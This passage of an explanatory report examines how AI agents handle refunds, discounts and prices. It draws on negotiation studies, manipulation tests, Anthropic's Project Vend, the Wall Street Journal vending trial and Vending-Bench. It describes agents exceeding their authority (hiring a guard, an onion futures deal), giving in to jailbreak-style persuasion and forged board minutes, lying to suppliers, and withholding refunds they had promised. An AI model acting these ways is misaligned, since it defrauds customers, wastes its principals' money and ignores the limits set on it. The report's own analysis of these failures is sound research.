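| Anger | 0.4% | 87% | 12% | 0% |

The buying agent decided whether to accept, and the instruction to be angry made it walk away, so the low rate for angry buyers doesn't show that sellers resisted them. All the rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half the negotiations, and no deal could respect both limits.

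The seller's price is a better guide to whether anger extracts money. Luca and colleagues found that sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, by about 13% of the retail price per round, compared with under 5% for happy ones. But they averaged the cuts in dollars and then divided by an average product price of about $1.5 million, so these percentages mostly reflect price cuts on houses.

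Angry buyers also left after six rounds on average, while happy buyers stayed for almost 14. If sellers make their largest concessions first, the average concession will be larger in a shorter negotiation. The car seller in the previous section cut its price by an average of $765 per concession over its first two concessions and $441 over all six, although its strategy never changed. The faster cuts for angry buyers may therefore be partly due to those buyers leaving earlier.

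Happy buyers closed almost twice as many deals as buyers with no emotion, at about the same discount. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, but only in the few deals they accepted. Their average discount may leave out more expensive offers that they rejected, as with the low budgets discussed earlier. But some sellers did give away too much. When GPT-4o mini bargained with a fearful copy of itself, completed deals averaged 4% below cost.

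An upset customer might also push an agent into breaking company rules. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 580 tasks in ten areas, including airlines, shops and banks. The simulated customers showed 22 emotions, from exasperation to relief, and could quit if the agent wasted their time. With one model playing the customers, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 56% of tasks on average but only 32% in all three attempts. When another model played the customers, GLM-5.3 did best, completing 79% on average and 67% in all three attempts.

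Even the stronger models often broke company policy, at rates that reached about 67% in telehealth and 91% in telecoms for some emotions. These violations appear to include actions the agent took without asking the customer to confirm them, which is a different problem from generosity. When Singh and colleagues sorted the errors in failed conversations from eight models, policy and interaction faults together made up only 4–10% of errors in each area. The most common single error was misreading the request, at 16%.

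The benchmark includes calm versions of the tasks, but these figures all come from the emotional versions, so they don't show how much the emotion contributed. Nor do they show emotional customers getting more money than they were owed. In a separate set of practice conversations, customers were frustrated or exasperated in 21% of the conversations they abandoned, compared with 12% of other failed conversations. As with the angry buyers, this is partly because the researchers designed the customers to leave.

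### Customers who set out to profit

In 2023, people who tried hard enough could get a chatbot to accept almost any price. Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, invited visitors at a public event to buy a used car from ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers told the model that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000, and it opened at $45,000. Across 41 negotiations, the average price was about $21,700. About a tenth of the participants got below $10,000. One person got the car for free, and the model agreed to pay another person to take it.

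Inventing defects worked much better than hostility, which didn't produce these prices. The model twice suggested ending a negotiation, once after a threat and once after an insult. But it sometimes cut the price again when a buyer repeated the same invented defect word for word. Under the earlier distinction, the first mention of a missing airbag is evidence, although false, while repeating it is only pressure.

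Schneider and colleagues told the model to negotiate hard but gave it no minimum price, so even giving the car away broke no explicit limit. Newer models with a stated limit usually keep to it in ordinary bargaining, as the test of 13 models in the previous section showed.

Customers who use tricks still sometimes get benefits that a company's rules don't allow. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 manipulative messages for ten kinds of service, each meant to get such a benefit. The messages used five families of tactics, such as disguising a request or trying to override the agent's instructions. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each agent's first reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

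| Type of service | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Airline support | about 56% |
| Hotel front desk | about 28% |
| Bank, car dealer and shopping hotline | roughly 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace | about 2–6% |

After adjustment for service type and judge, DeepSeek v3.2 gave in most often, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14%, GPT-4o at 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 6.5%. GPT-5 gave in more than twice as often as GPT-4o, although it is newer and more capable. All five models are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

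The car-dealer result is the closest later comparison to the 2023 study, but the two rates measure different things. The 2023 buyers could improvise for about eight minutes, while Zhang sent one prepared message and stopped after the reply. Each service also received only about ten messages on average, so the airline messages may just have been more persuasive than the others.

Most of the tactics were forms of deception rather than pressure. The family of tactics that relied most on high-pressure demands succeeded about 19% of the time, and success rates across families ranged from 10% to 26%. Zhang didn't test how the agents answered honest customers who asked for the same benefits, so it is unclear how much the tactics added. The agents also had no tools for issuing refunds, so an attempt counted as successful if the agent's reply went along with the customer. A refund tool with its own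 limit might still have blocked the payment.

### Why studies of pressure disagree

Studies of sycophancy outside customer service seem to conflict. In some, pressure changes many answers, and in others, the type of pressure hardly matters.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. They changed 4–11% of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 16–34% when the user told them they were wrong.

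Most of these changes made the answers worse. On average, 19% of trials went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. This should have lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a drop of about six, so the exact rates are doubtful. A single contradiction did more damage than a longer exchange in which the model listed reasons for and against its answer, so the study provides little support for the idea that longer conversations are worse.

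Yang and colleagues tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on facts, puzzles, opinions and personal choices. After the first answer, the user pushed three times for a particular reply. The wording of the pushes varied across 13 conditions, including plain repetition, appeals to authority, and despair.

The researchers then removed each factor from a statistical model to measure how much worse it predicted the results. The full model had a fit of 0.523. Removing the type of task lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the pressure tactic lowered it by 0.009. Plain repetition succeeded in 15% of conversations, while emotional appeals and bad arguments each succeeded in about 13%.

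These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Jittham compared pushing with not pushing, while Yang and colleagues had the user push in every conversation and compared tactics. Their small figure for tactics therefore means that despair works no better than repetition, but repetition may still have an effect. Of the models that had given in by the end, 84% first did so after the first push, which fits Jittham's finding that one contradiction can be enough.

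The tasks also differed in how easily the model could check the user's claim. On Yang and colleagues' hardest puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. Jittham's models initially judged only 60% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had little basis for keeping their answers and a large effect is unsurprising.

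| Study | What the agent had to decide | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jittham | Whether a review was genuine | No pushback, a neutral question or a contradiction | Changed answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Facts, puzzles, opinions and personal choices | Wording of the push | Whether the model adopted the user's answer |
| Borkakoty and colleagues | How to settle an unclear return | Customer | Type of outcome |
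| Luca and colleagues | What price to accept | Emotion of each side | Deals and prices |
| Zhang | How to answer a manipulative message | Tactic and type of service | Judges' scores |

### Does this carry over to refunds?

Whether an agent can check a claim probably matters for refunds too. An agent with access to the order record can confirm that a grinder came two days late, but not that the delay spoiled a party. The 2023 chatbot had no record of the car, so it couldn't tell an invented defect from a real one. An agent that responds to evidence can be misled when it can't check that evidence, so a company may lose more to plausible stories than to angry demands.

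With reasoning set to the maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped giving in on puzzles entirely. On personal choices, Claude endorsed what the user wanted 25% of the time, down from 44%, but Luna still did so about 90% of the time. Extra reasoning might help an agent check a complaint against the order record or work out a refund more than it helps the agent decide how much an apology is worth.

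However, the high rates for personal choices probably exaggerate the risk to a shop. People mostly bear the consequences of their own choices about how to live, so agreeing with them may be reasonable, whereas a refund costs someone else money. Yang and colleagues also didn't give the models the kind of instructions a company would write. An instruction to start low and pay more only for new facts would give the agent a rule to follow under pressure.

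Pressure may not need to be explicit. In tests of financial agents, *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found that users' implied preferences caused much more sycophancy than open contradiction. If this applies to refunds, a note in a customer's file that she expects generous treatment could increase refunds more than an angry message. The tests measured the quality of the agents' work, though, not payments to customers.

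The few effects measured in money are small. In the same test of 13 models, the other side's friendly or forceful wording cost agents the equivalent of $20 to $120 in the car example. Liu found no clear effect of urgency or false claims of authority. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests, as a possible explanation, that training models to be agreeable may cause them to concede too early.

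No study here tested the four versions of the grinder complaint and compared the payments in dollars. The best guess from the existing studies is that an angry tone adds little, a first objection may get a larger offer, and a story the agent can't check gets the most. The simulated customers also had only one conversation each, so they couldn't come back with a better story, unlike the staff in the next section who talked a shopkeeping agent into discounts.

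## What happened when agents set prices and discounts with real money?

In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were Anthropic employees, who paid real money.

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) was a small fridge, stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided what to stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes on its finances and email Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the shop's wholesaler without the agent's knowledge.

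The agent was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part of the instructions contains no limit on discounts and no request to keep customers happy. Anthropic doesn't state the opening balance, and it shows the losses on a chart without giving a total.

### Discounts for nearly everyone

The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and it let many other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become popular in the office. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

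It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. One employee pointed out that about 99% of the agent's customers were employees, so the discount was a price cut for nearly everyone. The agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

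The agent also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

The agent's stated goal was profit, so its behavior can't be explained by instructions that leave out cost, which an earlier section gave as a partial reason for overpayment. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. Missing information probably contributed too, since the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without first finding out what they cost.

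*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes similar results from seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. One of the two common mistakes Andon Labs names was giving discounts after explicit instructions not to, whereas the Project Vend agent had no discount limit to break. Andon Labs doesn't say how often agents gave these forbidden discounts.

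In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including store credit worth $50. A customer asked to buy a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 in credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 with the credit he had just bought. Another customer got it to promise a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and later cancelled orders, so most of the loss was never realized.

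At a customer's request, this agent had started every message with scores out of ten for the customer's "trust" and "business". Andon Labs thought the agent paid far more attention to these scores than to profit. The customer had in effect given it a new measure of success that ignored cost. Reminding the agents of their profit goal helped counteract this, whether Andon Labs or a well-meaning customer did it.

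### Stricter procedures and a manager

Anthropic changed much of the setup for the second phase, which it describes in a later *Project Vend* report (2025). Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. New tools showed the agent what it had paid for each item, kept records of customers and orders, and let it collect payment before ordering. The agent also had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London.

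The agent also got a manager, a second Claude agent named Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, required its approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a profit margin below 50%. Anthropic reports these changes after the manager's arrival:

| What the agents granted | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
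| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager agent refused more than a hundred requests from the shopkeeping agent to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Some of the requests may have been reasonable, and Anthropic doesn't classify them. Still, the two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots.

The fall in discounts may overstate how much stricter the business became, because customers were getting more money in other ways. A shop that gives 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $8 spends $360 on them. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives 20 discounts and 60 refunds and spends $520. Anthropic doesn't publish the dollar amounts for its own shop, so the total cost of its concessions could have risen or fallen.

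The business started to make money, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes, along with the research tools the agent used to follow them. The agent's quoted prices rose, and its delivery estimates became longer and more realistic. Anthropic gives the manager little credit and suspects it may even have been a hindrance. It attributes the drop in unwise discounts partly to better instructions, and adds that employees had grown tired of asking for deals.

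These explanations are Anthropic's judgment, since it kept changing the setup and never ran two versions side by side. The procedures could plausibly raise profits without making the agent more likely to refuse discounts, because an agent that opens with a price well above cost can give a customer a discount and still avoid a loss.

The agents also pursued deals that no discount limit would have covered. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would have paid the difference if the price rose, with no cap on its loss. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeping agent also had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported thefts from the fridge, it started negotiating to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which was below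 California's minimum wage.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the offices of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could message the agent running it. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) covers three weeks and two versions of the agent. The first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a person had to approve its purchases. The second ran on Sonnet 4.5, with the Seymour Cash manager, and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. The starting balance was $1,000.

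The first version was strict when only a few people were in the chat, and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. After the rest of the newsroom joined, one reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

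It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version at first refused requests for lower prices. The same reporter then forged the minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority and all profit-making sales. The shopkeeping agent warned the manager that the minutes were probably fraudulent, and the manager demanded confirmation from a named board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the forged decision, and everything was free again.

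The $80 limit applied to the agent's purchases, so it didn't stop the agent from giving away stock it already owned. Preventing this would require a matching limit on price cuts. The forged minutes fit the pattern from the tests of pressure, in which a false story the agent couldn't check seemed more effective than insistence. But the agent had already identified this fraud, so an inability to detect it isn't the whole explanation.

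Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as conversations and instructions filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than its public versions. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) in June that an agent was "really good" with one task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. But he thought AI could already replace the people running a vending machine business.

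These trials used real money, but they weren't controlled experiments. Most of the customers worked for AI companies or a newspaper, and many were trying to make the agent misbehave. Andon Labs saw several such attempts on most days at each location. Ordinary shoppers would probably push less hard, although a professional fraudster would have more to gain than a reporter would. No human shopkeeper handled the same requests for comparison, and the newsroom's second agent faced customers who had already practised on the first. The trials show that an agent told to make a profit can give much of it away, and that its early refusals don't reliably predict what it will do after a week of persuasion. They don't show how often this would happen in an ordinary shop.

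### Agents that kept the customers' refunds

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench 2, in which some newer models have failed in the opposite direction. The agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Its instructions are to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

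The website Claude World describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that Andon Labs published in February 2026, in which a simulated customer complained about an expired Snickers bar. The agent promised her $3.50 but then decided not to send it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". In its review of the year, the agent listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

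A shop may reasonably refuse a goodwill payment, but it owes any refund it has promised. The agent's score didn't count whether it kept promises, so customers affected the score only through later sales, and few of those remained toward the end of the year. This agent protected the principal's money and ignored what the customer was owed, whereas agents in the project's real shops neglected the principal's money to please customers.

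Later models varied:

- Blockchain.News's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) passes on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a version of the test in which several models compete. GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in the result, but he was citing Andon Labs' findings.
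- In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported no instances of the deception seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors.
- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had gone back to some of the earlier behaviour, such as inventing a competing quote to get a lower price from a supplier.
- In July, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs of the competitive version, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. This total doesn't reveal how many of the refund demands were justified.

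Opus 4.8 earned little, but the losses Andon Labs describes came from scams and bad deals rather than from honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It was also worse at negotiating with suppliers. Paying a few dollars for expired snacks would have made little difference to its earnings.

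Withholding refunds didn't guarantee a win either. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance when playing alone, at about $11,182. But in the July competition it finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

The wording of the goal probably contributed to the missing refunds, since "whatever it takes" encourages an agent to treat every payment as a loss. It can't be the only cause, because GPT-5.5 behaved better in the same benchmark, and the agent in Anthropic's office also had a profit goal but handed out discounts. The office agent was an older model with real customers pressing it for deals, so the two settings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the instruction. A useful test would run one model under each instruction, with the same customers, and count the discounts it grants and the promised refunds it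 fails to pay.

Until someone runs that test, a company with an overgenerous agent should be careful about telling it only to maximize profit, because the agent may cut back on refunds it owes before it gets better at judging when to make goodwill concessions. The instruction should state separately that the agent must pay what it has promised.

### Trading on behalf of employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on both sides of a sale in December 2025. It set up a classified-ads market for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack. They closed deals without asking the employees for approval, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods.

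Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one version counted. In that version, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. That is about $58 in purchases per person, so the agents as a group spent less than their total allowance, even before adding what they earned from sales. Anthropic doesn't report how spending varied between individuals.

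One agent announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100 on a bike. A seller offered a folding bike that needed repairs for $75, and they settled at $65. Unlike with the scripted counterparty described earlier, stating the limit didn't push the price all the way up to it. The seller might still have started lower without that information.

In two of the other markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The same buyer got the same bike for $38 when Haiku was selling it. Across items that sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large for a market where the average price was about $20 and half the items sold for $12 or less.

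The agents chose their own trades, so some of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining harder. No money or goods changed hands in the markets with Haiku, although the participants didn't know which market was real until they completed the survey.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A principal's satisfaction is weak evidence of a good price, because a person who sells a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

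Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and employees trading with colleagues had little reason to be ruthless.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents negotiated over who would get which. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did. The agents were trading books, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about how freely an agent would spend its principal's cash.

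The main weakness in the book market was that the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent was right 61% of the time about which of two books its principal would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. The same problem led to a more expensive mistake in Project Deal, where an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

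## What do chatbot refund and discount incidents show?

Apart from trials such as Project Vend, most public knowledge of overgenerous agents comes from news stories and a few legal rulings. These describe three kinds of failure: a chatbot misstates company policy, a user talks a chatbot into a promise it has no power to carry out, or an agent that can pay out money pays out too much. Only incidents in which the agent could pay are evidence of how agents use their spending and concession limits, and these incidents are the rarest and the worst documented.

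### Misstated policies

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. However, its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and then spent months emailing the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline refused the refund.

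Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

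Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never submitted them. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so Moffatt ended up with roughly the discount that the chatbot had described. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so two small errors in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

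The chatbot couldn't approve a refund and only directed Moffatt to a form. The only discretionary offer in the case was a $200 coupon from the airline, which Moffatt didn't accept. The case therefore provides no evidence about how freely an agent spends a refund budget. The chatbot may not have used a language model at all. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how it worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released.

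A chatbot can also invent a rule that works against customers. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. A support bot called Sam told them that this was expected under a new login policy, which didn't exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologized, and Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes him as saying that the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labels AI replies to support emails. The bot made a factual error but no decision about money, which the company made afterwards.

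### Promises the agent had no power to keep

In December 2023, a website visitor got a ChatGPT-powered chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1. Futurism reports that the chatbot called this a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies". The dealership didn't honor the offer. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealership's website, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

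A customer of a small British shop reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. The discount reached 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, and the shop's ordering system rejected the code. The customer still paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The shop cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes this story from an anonymous Reddit post of February 2026, so the details may be wrong.

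Both chatbots gave in to persistent users, but neither had a range of discounts to choose from. A chatbot told nothing about discounts may be more likely to invent one than an agent with a stated 10% limit is to exceed that limit.

A Toronto case from June 2026 is harder to classify. Zack Giacomelli asked a BMW dealership whether it would buy back his 2021 X3. Its online representative, Quinn, which turned out to be a chatbot, offered $27,162.79, enough to cover the remaining balance on the car. He countered with $28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian. Guessing Headlights' *How a BMW Dealer’s Mistake Showed the Pitfalls of AI Chatbots* reports that the dealership withdrew the offer and proposed about $20,000, but eventually honored the original price.

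According to Wheelfront, the chatbot arrived at the first figure by mistaking the amount owed on the car for its value, without considering its condition or mileage. If so, most of the overpayment came from a factual error. The extra $837 is closer to the concessions studied in earlier sections, because Giacomelli gave no new reason for it. There is no sign that the dealership had set a range for Quinn's offers. The dealership now leaves buyback offers to human employees.

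### Agents that could issue the money

Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president for software cybersecurity, described the case that comes closest to an agent misusing real authority. A customer talked a company's service agent into a refund that its policy didn't allow, then posted a positive review. The agent began granting more refunds outside the policy to get more positive reviews, according to Future Humanism. Shao and colleagues' simulated agent went wrong in almost the same way after one highly rated refund.

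The public evidence for the case is thin, though. Viswesan didn't name the company, and the accounts don't give the number or size of the refunds, or any spending limit. DigitalToday, summarizing a CNBC report, describes the cause more vaguely, as unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions. The refunds also violated the company's policy, so they don't show what the agent would have done with money it was free to grant.

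More dramatic stories circulate online, but they can't be verified and so shouldn't be counted as documented incidents. For example, Binary Bourbon (2025), a pseudonymous blog, describes an agent that took 47 minutes to approve $1.2 million in refunds to 8,432 customers, none of whom complained.

Some shops do give chatbots authority over prices. Nibble, a company founded in 2020, supplies online stores with a chatbot that haggles over specific items. The chatbot drew press attention for being stingy when a 404 Media reporter tried to get a better price on a light fixture, in an article titled *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*.

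### When a promise binds the company

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by a promise it never authorized if the company's own conduct gave the customer reasonable grounds to believe that the agent could make the promise. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this established rule to chatbots instead of waiting for new laws about AI.

The rule matters when customers can't see an agent's limit. In the airport lounge complaint described earlier, the customer couldn't see the $200 limit, so she had little reason to doubt the agent's offer of $300. If she had accepted, a real company might have owed her the full amount, even if its refund tool had blocked the payment.

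The company's main way out is to show that the promise was a mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out the American rule, under which a party can escape a contract if all four of these conditions hold:

- It was mistaken about a basic assumption behind the contract.
- The mistake had a material effect that harmed it.
- It did not bear the risk of the mistake.
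- The other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The $1 Tahoe clearly meets the fourth condition, because nobody could think $1 was the real price. Quinn's $27,162.79 is less clear, because it was about a third more than the dealership's later offer but a seller might reasonably have believed it. Any company could struggle to meet the third condition, since a court might decide that a business that lets software quote prices has accepted the risk of wrong ones. No court ruled on this in Toronto, where the dealership paid after CBC took up the story.

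The law protects companies better against absurd promises than plausible ones. It doesn't protect them from agents that drift toward spending their full limit. If an agent with a $200 limit sends a customer $200 for a late coffee grinder, the shop authorized the payment and can't easily ask for it back.

Court cases outside North America have had different outcomes. In China, a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, holding that an AI system can't make a legally recognized expression of intent, City News Service reports. In May 2026, however, a German court ruled against a company that denied responsibility for its chatbot's false statements about medical specialist titles, according to the law firm CMS. The claimant in that case wanted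 to stop the statements rather than enforce a promise.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than they seem to. In *Moffatt*, Rivers held Air Canada responsible for careless information that led a customer to buy tickets. He didn't treat the chatbot's reply as an offer from the airline. *Moffatt* is one small-claims decision, and the airline might have done better if it had submitted its contract, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents the case as the moment when companies' legal exposure became clear.

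### When a shopping agent exceeds its instructions

A shopping agent acts for the consumer, who may have to pay for its mistakes. An identity-security executive quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* said banks tend to treat these purchases as authorized because the user chose to give the agent access to the card. In November 2026, Kiplinger found that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against an agent's incorrect purchases.

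Wagman describes an agent that plans a family vacation within a $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. This case is harder than one in which the agent spends $5,400, which would at least break a clear instruction. In the vacation case, every payment was authorized and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the usual grounds for disputing a card payment don't fit well. Existing procedures might still help the family, but they don't clearly establish who bears the loss.

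Wagman wants the industry to decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by placing it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That would probably be the company whose model misread the dates if the family had stated them clearly, but it might be the family if they had written only "a weekend in June". The card industry did something similar when it made businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney took the simpler position that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

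Better records would help settle what the user asked for. Google's payment protocol uses signed records of what the user requested and approved, but Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, argues that these don't help once the agent has bought something the user didn't approve. A newer standard logs the terms an agent accepts and blocks riskier choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids much of the problem by requiring the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear because an agent that always has to ask does little more than speed up checkout.

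None of these proposals would help much if a shopper's agent paid $115 for headphones it could have bought for $85. If her limit was $115 and she got the headphones she wanted, she would struggle to show that anything went wrong.

### Why incidents give no rate

The Chevrolet chatbot is one of the few cases with some information about failed attempts. According to a headline in The Autopian, users tried to manipulate it more than 3,000 times over one weekend. Only a handful of screenshots went viral. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that far more attempts failed, and the Business Insider reporter saw logs in which the chatbot often refused. A full count of the successes still wouldn't show how the chatbot treated ordinary shoppers, who mostly asked about things like brake lights and service appointments.

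Incident databases rely heavily on news reports, so they favor newsworthy cases, such as a $1 car, over routine ones, such as a $50 voucher where $15 would have been enough. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, is based on three news reports, and the OECD's incident monitor collects its cases automatically from news sources. A company that made the voucher mistake in 10,000 complaints would lose $350,000, about fifty times the gap between the two BMW offers. Customers would have no reason to object, and the company might not notice.

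Wrongful refusals are also easy to miss, because many customers don't know what they are owed or give up. Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and waited until February 2024 for a ruling that awarded $812. If Moffatt had accepted the $200 coupon instead, the dispute would have left no public record.

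## How do human employees use the same kind of discretion?

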